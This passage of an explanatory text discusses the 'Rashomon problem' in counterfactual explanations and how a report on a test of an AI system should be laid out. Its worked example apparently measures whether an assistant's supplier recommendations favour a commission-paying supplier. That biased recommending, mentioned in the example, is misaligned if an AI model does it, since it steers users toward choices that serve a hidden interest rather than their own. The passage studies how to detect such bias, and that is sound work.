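A company can also choose among alternatives when it explains a decision to the person affected, because a single decision has many correct counterfactual explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) calls this the "Rashomon problem", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. In one of the paper's cases, a job applicant called Behm would have got an interview if he had not scored badly on personality tests. Depending on what those tests measured, that could give him grounds to contest the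 decision. Suppose he would also have got an interview with two more years' experience. If the company told him only this, its explanation would be correct, but it would leave out the one he might have used to contest the decision.

One safeguard is to write down the foils before running the test, as Rajput and colleagues did with their hypotheses. Another is to let someone with the opposite interest choose some of them. The tester should also include at least one realistic foil that lacks the consideration under test.

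### What a test report should state

A reader needs enough detail to work out which question the test answered. The table shows what a report should include, using the commission test as an example.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | Every option, its order in the prompt and whether the system could decline to choose | Alder and one rival at a time, in both orders, with no option to decline |
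| Reference value | What replaced the consideration | The instruction deleted, with nothing in its place |
| Measure | How the tester identified the choice, and any log-odds or probabilities | The supplier the assistant named, and its log-odds against the rival |
| Conditions held fixed | The rest of the prompt, and any related features the tester chose to change or keep | All prices and delivery times, and each supplier's commission |
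| Other foils | Every foil tried, why the tester chose it and the result | Dogwood, Elm and Fir, including the null result for Dogwood |

The report could say: "Deleting the instruction lowered Alder's log-odds by 3 against Elm and Fir, which pay no commission, but did not change them against Dogwood, which pays one. The assistant changed its recommendation only when the rival was Fir."

The average fall across the three rivals is 2, which matches none of the individual results. Separate results also show whether the differences make sense. Here they do, because the effect disappears exactly where the rival shares the consideration. If the effect varied among rivals that did not differ in this way, the tester would have reason to suspect noise or an unintended change in the prompt.

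The report should also include the number of foils compared and any correction for multiple comparisons, as Rastogi's did. With ten independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%.

The number of alternatives a tester needs depends on what they want to claim. One well-run contrast is enough to show that commissions influenced a recommendation. To claim that commissions had no influence, the tester needs null results against every alternative that could plausibly have revealed an influence, and a single positive result, like Fir's, refutes the claim.
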